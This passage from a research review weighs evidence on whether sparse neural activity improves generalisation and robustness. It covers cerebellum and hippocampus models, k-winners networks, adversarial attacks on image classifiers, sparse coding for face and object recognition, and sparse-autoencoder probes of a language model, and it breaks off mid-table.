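Weight sparsity had a different effect from activation sparsity. When each unit in the large layer received only four inputs, as in the cerebellum, performance and the best activity level stayed about the same as with full connections. With a fixed total number of connections, a small number per unit was best for every task tested. Sparse connections work this well only if each input neuron responds to a mixture of task variables, and they greatly reduced performance when each input neuron carried only one.

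These results apply to layers with random weights, and the formula for the error also assumes an extremely large layer and evenly distributed inputs. In the tests, new cases came from the same distribution as the training examples or were noisy copies of them, so the results don't show whether sparse activity helps when the distribution changes.

*Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) studies codes made by a random expansion followed by the k-winners rule. A linear read-out of such a code can approximate functions of the original input, and the number of units it needs depends on the input's dimension as well as the function's smoothness. Real inputs often vary in far fewer ways than they have dimensions. The k-winners rule can't take advantage of this, but a slightly different way of choosing the active units can. So two codes with equally few active units can differ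 in how well they suit the data.

Sinha and Tosh's *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations* shows that a simple linear function of a very sparse random code can estimate, at an optimal rate, how densely data points are packed in different regions. The task is density estimation rather than label prediction, and it differs from the problem in Xie and colleagues' model.

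### Sparse codes for examples, denser codes for concepts

A brain may need to remember a particular pair of shoes as well as what shoes have in common. Kang and Toyoizumi propose that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, stores two codes for each experience. A sparse code keeps experiences distinct, and a denser one lets them merge into concepts.

The model uses pictures of sneakers, trousers and coats. A network first turns each picture into a pattern across 1,024 units, with 10% of them active. Random connections then carry this pattern to a memory of 2,048 units by two routes. The direct route activates 20% of the memory's units. The other passes through a layer of 8,192 units, with only 0.5% of them active, and activates 2% of the memory's units.

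The average correlation between patterns is 0.09 for the denser codes and 0.01 for the sparse ones. Two of the denser codes therefore share about 111 of their 410 active units, compared with 82 by chance, while two of the sparse codes share about one of their 41.

The memory is similar to a Hopfield network and stores both codes of each picture together, with more weight on the sparse one. To retrieve a memory, the researchers start the network from a stored pattern with 1% of its units flipped and let it settle. They then measure how much the result overlaps with the stored example or with a concept. They define a concept, such as a sneaker, by the units most often active across its examples.

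With a high threshold, the network retrieves the sparse code of the particular sneaker, even after storing many others. With a low threshold, more units can become active, and the result depends on how many examples the network has stored. With more than one or two per concept, it can no longer retrieve the denser codes of individual pictures. After it has stored many, every sneaker leads to the same pattern, which looks like the average sneaker, even though the network never stored that average.

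The concept arises because the sneakers' codes overlap. Each new example strengthens the connections between the units that sneakers have in common, while the connections specific to one picture matter less and less. If the codes hardly overlap, there are few shared connections to strengthen. In simulations with random patterns, the network needed fewer examples to form a concept when the denser codes were more strongly correlated.

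Unlike the other models, this one doesn't identify a best activity level. Kang and Toyoizumi chose levels of 2% and 20% in advance, and used 50% for the denser codes in their simulations with random patterns. The range of conditions in which the network could retrieve both examples and concepts changed little with the activity level of the sparse codes. The model shows that sparse and denser codes are both useful, and that a single network can switch between them by changing its threshold.

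They then tried a related idea on an ordinary artificial network trained on images of handwritten digits. One task was to classify digits in new images. The other was to recall which of several arbitrary sets each training image belonged to, even when the image was corrupted. A penalty on correlations between the codes of different images made the network better at recalling sets but worse at classifying new digits. When the penalty applied to only half the units in the last hidden layer, a network that had to do both tasks did well on both.

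The penalty acted on the correlation between codes, not on the number of active units, although the half of the layer with the penalty also became sparser under some conditions. This result supports the idea that overlap between related inputs is important for generalisation, but is only indirect evidence about sparsity. The kind of correlation also matters, since an existing penalty that reduces correlations between units, rather than between the codes of different images, improved the classification of new digits.

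### Very sparse codes with learned features

A defender of very sparse codes can object that random connections are a poor test. In the 40-unit example, the cat and the dog share three of their four active units, an overlap of 75% at an activity level of 10%. With random connections, the table above gives 32% for a cat and a dog at that level. If the shared units represent features such as fur and four legs, the overlap can stay at 75% even if the code grows to 2,048 units with four active. The overlap then depends on what the units represent, and lowering the activity level need not reduce it for related inputs.

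Several models support this reply. Babadi and Sompolinsky showed that very sparse codes work well when the connections encode the clusters. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* analyses networks that learn their own features, and finds that a unit's response to an input depends mainly on the input's class. The resulting codes can be sparse, depending on the type of unit. Members of the same class then have similar codes because of training.

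In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained networks to repeat lists of made-up words, each with one of ten initial consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants. A network trained on 30 of the 1,000 possible words failed badly on new words, while one trained on 300 did very well. The successful networks had learned local codes, which goes against the common view that generalisation requires many units to represent each item.

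However, Bowers and colleagues write that sparseness "was not the critical factor". They distinguish a sparse code, where few units respond to a given input, from a selective one, where a given unit responds to few inputs. A code can have either property without the other. Their two networks differed in the number of training words. Training on more words puts more pressure on a network to learn parts that it can recombine, and gives it less opportunity to treat each word as a separate item.

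Keeping related inputs similar can also make them harder to tell apart. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares two models of how neurons respond to combinations of colour and shape. In one, neurons have random mixed selectivity, which makes all the combinations easy to tell apart but generalises poorly. In the other, neurons respond only to what the current task requires, which generalises well but makes other distinctions harder. Learned features can therefore give a better balance between discrimination and generalisation for one task without removing the trade-off for others.

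The defenders' reply rules out a general claim that very sparse codes generalise badly. But it also gives a different reason why they generalise well, which is that their units represent features shared by related inputs. Bowers and colleagues' networks developed selective units without a limit on how many could be active, so such a limit can't explain their selectivity. Testing whether the limit itself leads to better features requires training networks with and without it and comparing their performance on new cases.

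## Experiments that force networks to keep few units active

Ahmad and Scheinkman ran such a comparison in 2019, in the same paper as their matching calculations. Their sparse networks used the k-winners rule. Majani and colleagues had designed a network in 1989 that could pick out the k largest of a list of numbers (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*), and Makhzani and Frey used the rule in k-sparse autoencoders in 2013. Ahmad and Scheinkman built it into classifiers and measured how well the classifiers coped with noise.

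### How a k-winners layer works

In an ordinary layer, each unit adds up its weighted inputs, and an activation function such as ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. A k-winners layer processes each input as follows:

1. Each of the n units computes its weighted sum as usual.
2. The layer multiplies each sum by the unit's boost coefficient, b, which is higher for units that have rarely won.
3. The k units with the highest results win.
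4. The winners output their original sums, without the boost, and all other units output zero.
5. The layer updates its record of how often each unit wins.

During training, an input changes the incoming weights of the winners only. This can let a few units take over, because units that win early learn more and then win even more often. Boosting counteracts this. If d is a running average of how often a unit wins, its boost coefficient is

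b = e^(β(k/n − d)),

where β sets the strength of boosting. After each input, d becomes (1 − α)d + α if the unit won and (1 − α)d if it lost, so α sets how quickly the average changes.

Suppose 100 of 700 units can win and β is 1.5. Boosting multiplies a unit's sum by 1.24 if the unit hasn't won recently and by 0.28 if it always wins. A unit that wins one time in seven, which is an equal share, keeps its sum unchanged. *A Mathematical Formalization of Hierarchical Temporal Memory's Spatial Pooler* (2016) compares Numenta's earlier version of boosting to the "conscience" mechanism DeSieno proposed for competing units.

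Boosting pushes the layer to use all its units about equally across the data. This keeps the code close to the random, evenly spread patterns that the counting arguments depend on. But it also pushes the network away from a sparse hypothesis, which would leave most units unused.

Ahmad and Scheinkman made two other choices that affect what their results mean. They connected each unit in the last hidden layer to only a random subset of the layer's inputs, so their networks had weight sparsity as well as activation sparsity. They also let 50% more units stay active during testing than during training, because this slightly improved accuracy.

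### Noisy digits and spoken words

The first test used MNIST's handwritten digits. Each network had one or two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by a hidden layer and an output layer. In the sparse network with two convolutional layers, 8.7%, 29.3% and 14.3% of units were active during training in the three hidden layers, counting the convolutional ones. These levels are all far above the 0.05% to 2% that Numenta recommends for SDRs.

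Ahmad and Scheinkman added noise to the test images by setting randomly chosen pixels to a value near white. They tested each of the 10,000 images at 11 noise levels, from 0% to 50% of pixels, for a total of 110,000 classifications. Over ten training runs, the two-layer sparse network averaged 103,764 correct classifications and the two-layer dense network averaged 97,040. On the noisy images alone, the sparse network was right about 94% of the time and the dense one about 87%.

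The dense network was slightly more accurate on clean images (99.31% compared with 99.09%). The gap in noise tolerance was larger for the networks with a single convolutional layer. The sparse one made 100,306 correct classifications and the dense one made 74,569, though the sparse one was again less accurate on clean images (98.41% compared with 99.14%).

The second test used recordings of people saying the digits "zero" to "nine", from the Google Speech Commands dataset. To add noise, the researchers blended each recording with white noise, again at 11 levels. These networks all had two convolutional layers:

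| Network | Accuracy on clean recordings | Correct across all noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 96.37% | 8,730 |
| Dense, with 50% dropout | 95.69% | 7,681 |
| Sparse (10% of hidden units active) | 96.65% | 11,233 |
| Sparser (6.7% of hidden units active) | 96.57% | 10,752 |

The sparse network got 29% more right than the dense one across the noise levels. Reducing activity further, and using fewer connections, didn't help.

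Dropout also silences units during training, typically half of them, but it chooses them at random and uses all of them at test time. Although it is a standard regulariser, in these experiments it made the dense network worse on both clean and noisy speech. On MNIST, carefully tuned dropout sometimes made dense networks slightly more robust, but they still did much worse than the sparse ones. Adding dropout to sparse networks consistently lowered their accuracy.

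These results support step 1 of the argument in a setting the counting proofs don't cover, where noise affects the input and the network has learned its own features. They give little support to the claim that sparse activity generally helps with new cases, since accuracy on clean data fell slightly in one test and rose slightly in the other. The experiments used two small datasets, with only one kind of noise each.

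### Which ingredient matters?

Ahmad and Scheinkman also trained hybrids of their two-layer MNIST networks:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Correct out of 110,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense throughout | 99.31% | 97,040 |
| Sparse throughout | 99.09% | 103,764 |
| Dense convolutional layers, sparse third layer | 99.13% | 100,318 |
| Sparse convolutional layers, dense third layer | 98.89% | 102,328 |
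| Sparse activity throughout, but no sparse weights | 98.20% | 100,322 |
| Sparse convolutional layers, third layer with sparse weights but dense outputs | 98.92% | 70,566 |

They concluded that sparsity helps at any level of the network, but sparse weights helped only when combined with sparse activity. Giving the third layer sparse weights raised the score from 100,322 to 103,764 when the layer used k-winners, but cut it from 102,328 to 70,566 when the layer's outputs were dense.

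Such a large drop is hard to interpret, because the paper reports the share of non-zero weights in that layer as 0.3% in the text but 30% in the list of parameters. At 0.3%, each unit would probably have only a few inputs, so a poor result wouldn't be surprising.

A commenter in the Numenta forum's discussion of Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper attributes the robustness to the combination of sparse weights and k-winners with boosting, rather than to sparse weights alone. The table partly supports this. Sparse activity with ordinary weights gave about half the improvement over the dense network that the combination gave. The role of boosting is unknown because every sparse network used it. The experiment is also difficult to repeat exactly because the paper gives no value for α, as a forum user noticed when trying to write the layer from scratch.

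Width may have played a part too. The fully sparse network had 64 filters in its second convolutional layer, while the dense one had 30. The hybrid with dense convolutional layers also had 30 filters there, and it had fewer units in its third layer than the dense network. It still got about 3,300 more images right than the dense network, so width doesn't explain the whole effect. In the speech experiment, the dense network and the main sparse one had the same number of filters and hidden units.

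Later work shows that weight sparsity can improve robustness without any limit on activity. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, studied training methods that regularly remove a network's least important connections and grow new ones elsewhere. An image classifier with half its weights set to zero did better than its dense counterpart on 18 of 19 types of image corruption, including noise, blur and changes in contrast.

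Wu and colleagues also tested networks with only 10% of the weights removed on a larger benchmark, ImageNet-C. Under the most severe impulse and Gaussian noise, one method's relative accuracy gain over the dense network was almost 25%. The gains were largest for noise that changes from pixel to pixel. They think this is because the sparse networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns.

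Their results don't contradict the hybrid's poor result on MNIST, where the zero weights stayed in their random initial positions. But they show that tolerance to pixel noise isn't evidence of a special benefit from having few active units. For activation sparsity itself, *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that a top-k image transformer was more robust to three kinds of noise on ImageNet-C with a suitable k.

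### Cycling the activity budget

Noise tolerance is one kind of generalisation, but the simplicity argument also predicts better accuracy on new, undamaged cases. Wang (2026), in *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, looked for this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. He reasoned that a network that works at many activity levels has probably learned better features than a network that works at a single level.

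Training starts with no limit on activity. After each pass through the training data, the network has to work with a slightly smaller share of its activations, keeping only the strongest in each layer. When it can no longer classify the training images well enough, the limit disappears and the cycle starts again. Wang tried two schedules:

| Training | Reduction after each pass | Limit removed when smoothed training accuracy | Best test accuracy |
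|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | None | – | 86.9% |
| Schedule 1 | 1 percentage point | Falls by 1 point from the previous pass | 87.97% |
| Schedule 2 | 2% of the current share | Is more than 20 points below its best | 88.02% |

The training left out other common regularisers, such as dropout, weight decay and random changes to the images, to make any effect of sparse activity easier to see.

The improvement of about 1.1 percentage points comes from comparing the highest test accuracy reached during training in one run of each method. Wang reports that the best results came after the activity budget had returned to a relatively high level, not while it was shrinking. He concludes that making the network sparser doesn't directly improve generalisation, and that the benefit may come from alternating between sparse and dense phases.

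That explanation needs further tests, because Wang compared cycling only with ordinary training, not with a constant limit on activity or another repeated disturbance. If cycling through different amounts of dropout worked equally well, for example, the benefit wouldn't depend on keeping the strongest units.

He also notes that the network's activity stayed fairly low even without a limit, because ReLU already silences many units. Most experiments of this kind therefore compare networks that are forced to be sparse with networks that are already somewhat sparse, not with networks where every unit is active.

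### A test on 121 tasks

Asghari, Ram and Sinha published a much larger comparison in October 2026, *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on 73 classification tasks and 48 regression tasks, which involve predicting a number. They varied the width of the hidden layer from 1 to 256 times the number of inputs. For each task and width, they compared a k-winners layer with a ReLU layer, using the same three random splits of the data and the same training procedure. The sparse layers had no boosting or sparse weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of limiting activity.

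The table shows the median difference in test accuracy on the classification tasks, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that the sparse layer did worse.

| Active units | 4 times as wide as the input | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| 3% | −0.59 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| 1% | −2.42 | −2.00 | −0.99 | −0.35 |

With 10% of units active, the sparse layer did about as well as the ReLU layer. Lower activity usually reduced accuracy, especially in narrow layers. Forcing the layer to be sparser did not clearly improve results on new cases at any of these widths.

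Wider layers may tolerate lower activity levels because the same percentage leaves more units active. With 30 inputs, a layer four times as wide has 120 units, so an activity level of 1% leaves one active. A layer 256 times as wide has 7,680 units, so the same level leaves 77 active. Asghari and colleagues can't separate the effect of width from that of the number of active units. In the counting arguments, matching on four active units was likewise far less reliable than matching on 20.

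Learning the connections also made less difference in wide layers. It improved the accuracy of sparse layers over fixed random connections by a median of 3.4 points when the layers were as wide as the input, but by only 0.13 points when they were 256 times as wide. So the harm that random connections do in theory can be quite small on real tasks if the layer is wide enough.

On the regression tasks, narrow sparse layers did worse than ReLU layers. When the layers were as wide as the input, the median drop in R² (the share of the variation in the answers that the model explains) was 0.044. At 16 times the input width and above, the difference was negligible. This fits Xie and colleagues' model of the cerebellum, which predicts that low activity does more harm when the answer varies smoothly, but the regression tasks also differ from the classification tasks in other ways.

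The experiment also tested whether sparse activity acts as a regulariser, which often makes a network fit its training data less closely but perform better on new data. The sparse (k-winners) layers did roughly the opposite on classification tasks when the layer was at least eight times as wide as the input. They were more accurate than ReLU layers on the training data, by a median of 0.7 to 1.6 points, but no more accurate on the test data. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore larger for the sparse layers, by a median of 0.85 to 1.41 points.

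This is strong evidence against the idea that limiting activity prevents memorisation. It fits the worst-case bounds of Li, Sha and colleagues, under which a layer with fewer active units can store more separate answers. The comparison even slightly favoured the sparse layers, because Asghari and colleagues tuned the activity level of those layers on validation data, while the ReLU layers had no equivalent setting.

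Sparse codes did show one advantage. Replacing every winner's value with 1, so that the code records only which units are active, lowered classification accuracy by less than half a point at every width. This supports the idea that the set of active units carries nearly all the useful information. The same replacement in wide ReLU layers lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points, and in the widest layers the binary sparse codes were 0.5 to 0.6 points more accurate than the binary dense ones.

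To test whether the results hold in deeper networks, Asghari and colleagues trained an image classifier called an MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds at each of three widths. Keeping 10% of units active in its wide layers lowered accuracy by an average of 0.04 percentage points. Keeping 3% active lowered it by 3.5 points in the narrowest version and 1.8 in the widest. Results were similar for small language models.

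In the same experiment, the ordinary MLP-Mixers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.9 points. If Wang's network varies as much, chance could explain much of the 1.1-point improvement it showed in a single run.

### When the textures change

All these tasks drew their test cases from the same distribution as the training data. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions with the texture replaced by the style of an unrelated image. Networks that classify photographs tend to rely on texture, such as an animal's fur, while people rely more on shape.

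They added a layer that keeps the strongest 20% of responses in each channel and sets the rest to zero. A channel is the set of one filter's responses at every position in the image. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, for two sets of ten classes from ImageNet:

| Network | Set 1, ordinary | Set 1, restyled | Set 2, ordinary | Set 2, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
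| Strongest 20% of responses | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| The same, but each response replaced by the channel's average | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

With the sparse layer, accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points on restyled images and by about 2 points on ordinary ones. This is the most encouraging result so far for the claim that sparse activity helps when the distribution changes. Texture here resembles the red pixel in Aaronson and colleagues' example, because it predicts the class during training but not in the test.

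The researchers' explanation is that strong responses mostly represent shape and weak ones mostly represent texture. To test this, they generated images that matched only the weak responses of a trained network, and got textures with little structure. They also found that keeping only the strongest responses made existing networks rely more on shape without any further training. (Their measure of this, the share of correct answers that match the shape rather than the texture, can rise even if the network gets fewer answers right overall.)

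So the benefit seems to come from what the discarded responses represent. The sparse layer removes information about texture, which helps if texture is misleading. If a task depended on texture, such as telling silk from wool, the same layer might well do harm. A rule based on shape is also not obviously simpler than one based on texture. Because the layer selects positions within each channel, all the filters stay in use, so the network needn't depend on fewer features.

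### Adversarial inputs

Adversaries usually search for damaging changes to an image with the gradient of the network's error, which shows how the error would respond to a slight change in each pixel. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker repeatedly updates the image x by

x ← x + a × sign(∇L(x)),

where L is the error and a is a small step size. After each step, the attacker moves any pixel that has changed too much back within the allowed limit. For photographs like those in CIFAR-10, this limit is often 8/255 of the full range of brightness, which people can barely see.

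Xiao and colleagues proposed k-winners as a defence because it makes these gradients useless. When a tiny change to the image swaps two units near the cut-off, the next layer loses one unit's contribution and gains another's, so the output jumps. The gradient doesn't capture this jump because it describes only what happens while the set of active units stays the same. The jumps are larger when fewer units are active. Xiao and colleagues prove that for a wide layer with random weights, even small changes to the input almost always alter the set of active units.

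This reasoning nearly reverses the original argument for SDRs. Numenta argues that SDRs are robust because a slightly altered input keeps nearly the same code, while the defence works because the code changes so easily. Both can be true to some extent. If one of 100 active units is replaced, the new code still shares 99 units with the old one, but that single swap can make the gradient misleading.

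Xiao and colleagues also explain why networks with so many jumps can still learn. They prove that in a wide enough layer, different training inputs activate completely separate sets of units, so the network can adjust its output for each input almost independently. But such a network could also memorise its data like a lookup table. In practice, the sets overlap somewhat.

In the first tests, the defence appeared to work. Keeping about 10% of units active worked best, and below that, accuracy fell sharply on both clean and altered images. But these tests mostly used attacks that followed the gradient for only 20 to 40 steps. To simulate attackers without access to the network's gradients, Xiao and colleagues used adversarial images made for another network.

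Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined k-winners along with 12 other defences. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. They first ran PGD for 400 steps and found that the error jumped up and down instead of rising steadily. When they plotted the error for a slightly altered image, it stayed nearly constant over a tiny range, then jumped to a new level and stayed nearly constant again. PGD follows the slope of the error at the current image, and within these flat ranges the slope doesn't show which larger changes would raise the error.

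They therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall direction. After 100 steps in that direction, the attack succeeded on almost every image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 10% of units active in the k-winners networks:

| Network | Clean images | Attacks by Xiao and colleagues | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
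| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| k-winners, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-winners, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial images as well as ordinary ones. It works only if the training attack finds images that fool the network. With k-winners, misleading gradients also weakened the training attack, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that k-winners isn't an effective defence and even makes adversarial training worse. They add that some version of the defences they broke might still improve robustness, but that showing this would take a strong adaptive evaluation.

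The problem was common at the time. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning. In all but one of 49 cases, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the defence's original evaluation had, and in 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the original evaluation of k-winners left out an important kind of attacker, who has the whole training set and can query the network but can't see its gradients.

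Similar claims continue to appear. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) reports that networks trained with a brain-inspired learning rule stayed about as accurate under PGD for changes up to a moderate size, while the accuracy of ordinary networks dropped sharply. The k-winners networks also resisted PGD better than ordinary ones, but they lost that advantage when someone designed an attack for them. A flat accuracy curve under PGD can mean that a network is robust or that its gradients are misleading, and an adaptive attack is needed to find out which.

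## Experiments that compare sparse and dense codes of the same data

Limiting activity inside a network changes how the whole network learns, so it is hard to tell how much any difference in accuracy is due to the code. A cleaner experiment is to encode the same data twice, once sparsely and once densely, train the same kind of classifier on each code, and compare the classifiers on new cases. Computer-vision researchers argued over such comparisons around 2011, and researchers who study the inner workings of language models have run them again more recently.

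### Recognising faces

Wright, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, used training photographs themselves as the dictionary, with several for each person. To identify a new photograph y, their method solves

minimise Σ|xᵢ| + Σ|eⱼ| subject to Ax + e = y.

The columns of A are the training photographs, x gives each one's weight in the mixture, and e holds a correction for each pixel. Both terms are L1 penalties, so the solution uses few photographs and corrects few pixels. The method then picks the person whose photographs, weighted by x, leave the smallest error. It did well in laboratory conditions, even when something covered part of the face.

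Shi and colleagues (2011), in *Is Face Recognition Really a Compressive Sensing Problem?*, argued that face data lack the sparsity that compressive sensing theory requires. They reported that ordinary least squares, with no sparsity penalty, was more accurate, more robust and much faster than the sparse method.

Supporters of a rival method, collaborative representation, objected more specifically to the sparse x. They still mixed everyone's photographs but penalised the squares of the strengths, which left nearly all the photographs active. On standard face databases, this recognised people about as well as the original method and took far less computation. In their view, the original method worked because it combined different people's photographs. There are usually too few photographs of one person to reproduce a new photograph of them, but faces are similar enough for other people's photographs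 to supply what is missing.

Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2011), in *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition*, replied to Shi and colleagues with new tests. One of the least-squares methods they tested also had a set of patterns for reproducing sunglasses and scarves. The table gives the share of faces that each method recognised:

| Test photographs | Sparse method | Least squares | Least squares with patterns |
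|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% of pixels corrupted at random | 100% | 83.4% | 81.2% |
| 70% of pixels corrupted at random | 90.7% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| 30% of the face behind a block | 98.5% | 87.4% | 92.7% |
| 50% of the face behind a block | 65.3% | 60.9% | 66.2% |
| Sunglasses | 87% | 59.5% | 83% |
| Scarf | 59.5% | 85% | 82.5% |

The sparse method was far better with random corruption, but it did worst on scarves, which cover more than 40% of the face. In a further test at higher resolution, it recognised 80% of faces overall, compared with 77.75% for least squares with patterns. It led because it handled changes of expression better, especially screaming faces (88% compared with 59%). On the six sets of photographs with sunglasses or scarves, the sparse method averaged 75%, compared with 78%. It also took over four minutes per photograph.

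Wright and colleagues attribute the robustness to the sparse error term e. If five readings of the same quantity are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 100, the estimate with the smallest squared error is their mean, 28, which the one bad reading pulls far from the others, whereas the estimate with the smallest absolute error is their median, 10. In the same way, penalising the absolute size of corrections lets the method disregard a minority of bad pixels.

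The sparsity here is in the damage, not the code. The tests changed the treatment of x and e together, so they can't show that using few training photographs made recognition robust. All three methods were perfect on undamaged photographs, where only the code could make a difference.

*Sparseness helps* (2015), a later reply that did address the code, found that sparseness contributes to accuracy in collaborative representation. Its method combines a sparse and a dense code of the same image, and was more accurate than the best collaborative methods on two face databases, one set of objects and one set of human actions. So adding the sparse code to the dense one helped, but this doesn't show that the sparse code should replace the dense one.

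### Sparse features for recognising objects

Faces are an unusual case because the photographs are aligned and look much alike. In *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2011) compared sparse and dense codes on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. Both codes used the same small image filters, which they learned with Olshausen and Field's sparse coding procedure. For the dense code, they measured how strongly each filter responded at every position in the image. For the sparse code, they searched for a few filter responses that together reproduced the image.

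On clean images, the dense code did at least as well, and accuracy fell sharply as the code became sparser. The researchers also added noise to the CIFAR-10 images. The table shows accuracy, with the share of non-zero responses in brackets:

| Noise | Dense code | Mildly sparse code | Very sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight Gaussian noise | 69.4% | 67.1% (58%) | 54.4% (11%) |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 60.3% | 63.5% (69%) | 59.9% (17%) |
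| One random line | 48.5% | 47.0% (51%) | 31.8% (9%) |
| One to three random lines | 35.2% | 33.5% (49%) | 15.1% (9%) |

Sparsity helped only against strong Gaussian noise, and only when more than half the responses remained. The sparse coding formula assumes Gaussian noise, so the method can treat it as error and leave it out. The filters can reproduce a line drawn across the image, however, so the method uses its few active responses to represent the line rather than the object. Robustness therefore depends on whether the noise resembles the filters.

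The number of active responses didn't determine accuracy either. The researchers also computed sparse codes with matching pursuit, which adds one response at a time. With the same number of active responses, these codes reconstructed the images about as well but gave much lower accuracy. They suggest that matching pursuit picks up details specific to individual images, which makes the codes for images of the same class less alike. Generalisation was also worse in the models of neural populations when related inputs had dissimilar codes.

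Sparsity did seem useful for learning the filters, since those learned with a sparsity penalty beat random filters even when the code that used them was dense. This partly supports the idea that limiting activity leads to better features, but the study did not include filters learned without the penalty. A standard set of hand-designed filters did almost as well after whitening, which removes correlations between neighbouring pixels.

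Another complication is that the classifier never received a sparse code. The system pooled responses from neighbouring positions before classification, and the pooled code was dense in every experiment.

### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

Sparse coding involves learning a dictionary and then using it to encode new images. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, tested these separately by pairing dictionaries from one method with encoders from another. Each dictionary had 1,600 elements for encoding small patches of CIFAR-10 images, and a linear classifier used the pooled codes. Some of the pairings gave these accuracies:

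| Dictionary | One active element | Up to 10 active | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 65.8% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random patches from the images | 70.1% | 71.6% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned by sparse coding | 70.8% | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Learned with one active element per patch | 71.4% | 76.0% | 78.7% | 78.9% |

The soft threshold encoder measures how well each element matches the patch, subtracts a constant and sets anything negative to zero. It did about as well as sparse coding, which solves an optimisation problem for every patch.

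The encoder mattered more than the dictionary. With the two best encoders, every dictionary except the one made of random numbers worked well, including one made of 1,600 patches cut from the training images. This weakens the case that sparse coding generalises well because it discovers the true causes of images. Coates and Ng conclude that the main strength of sparse coding is its non-linear encoding, and that a dictionary only needs to cover the range of likely inputs.

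Increasing the number of active elements from one to as many as ten (from about 0.06% to 0.6% of the dictionary) raised accuracy for every dictionary in the table. Both levels are within the range that Numenta typically uses, so even within that range the sparsest code was not the most accurate.

The experiment also compared sparse and dense codes almost directly. With random patches as the dictionary and a threshold of zero, the code kept every match, storing positive and negative ones separately, and accuracy on ordinary new images was 76.0%. Using the best threshold, which discarded weak matches, raised accuracy to 78.1%.

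This seems to contradict Rigamonti's results. In *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification*, Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (2014) looked for the reason. They ran Coates and Ng's published code and confirmed that the threshold helped, with accuracy of 78.2% compared with 75.8% without it. But that code cuts images into heavily overlapping patches, so it records the same detail many times. The threshold no longer helped when they used greyscale patches that didn't overlap, or when they used very few filters. They concluded that sparse encoding improves classification when the features are redundant, because it removes weak responses that add little.

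### When labels are scarce

A regulariser should help most when there are few labelled examples, and Coates and Ng found this pattern when they compared sparse coding with the soft threshold. On CIFAR-10, the two were equally accurate with many labels, but sparse coding was much better with few. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, sparse coding reached 59.0% accuracy and the soft threshold 54.9%. On Caltech-101, with 30 labelled images per class and the same dictionary for both methods, sparse coding reached 72.6% and the soft threshold 67.7%. Adjusting the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 responses stayed active, much as the k-winners rule does, raised the soft threshold's accuracy to 70.1%.

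These results are among the best evidence that a sparse code acts as a regulariser. However, the soft threshold also produces a sparse code, so the comparison is between two sparse encoders. In sparse coding, an element that already explains part of a patch reduces the need for similar elements, whereas the soft threshold treats each element separately. Sparse coding's advantage with few labels may come from this competition between elements, not from the number of active elements.

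### Probing language models

Language models provide a different test because their activations are already learned features. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical. A dense probe uses the activations directly, while a sparse probe passes them through a sparse autoencoder and uses a few of the autoencoder's units.

This should be a favourable test of the simplicity argument. The autoencoder's activations are sparse, and a probe on a few of its units is also a sparse hypothesis. If the units represent real concepts, the probe should be able to rely on the right concept and ignore accidental features of the training data.

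In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse and dense codes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 autoencoder units whose average activity differed most between the two answers. They compared this with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the original, dense activations.

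They tested whether sparse probes would help someone who already had the dense methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data, first choosing among only the dense methods and then with sparse probes added. With plenty of balanced data, sparse probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

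The researchers expected sparse probes to do better in harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
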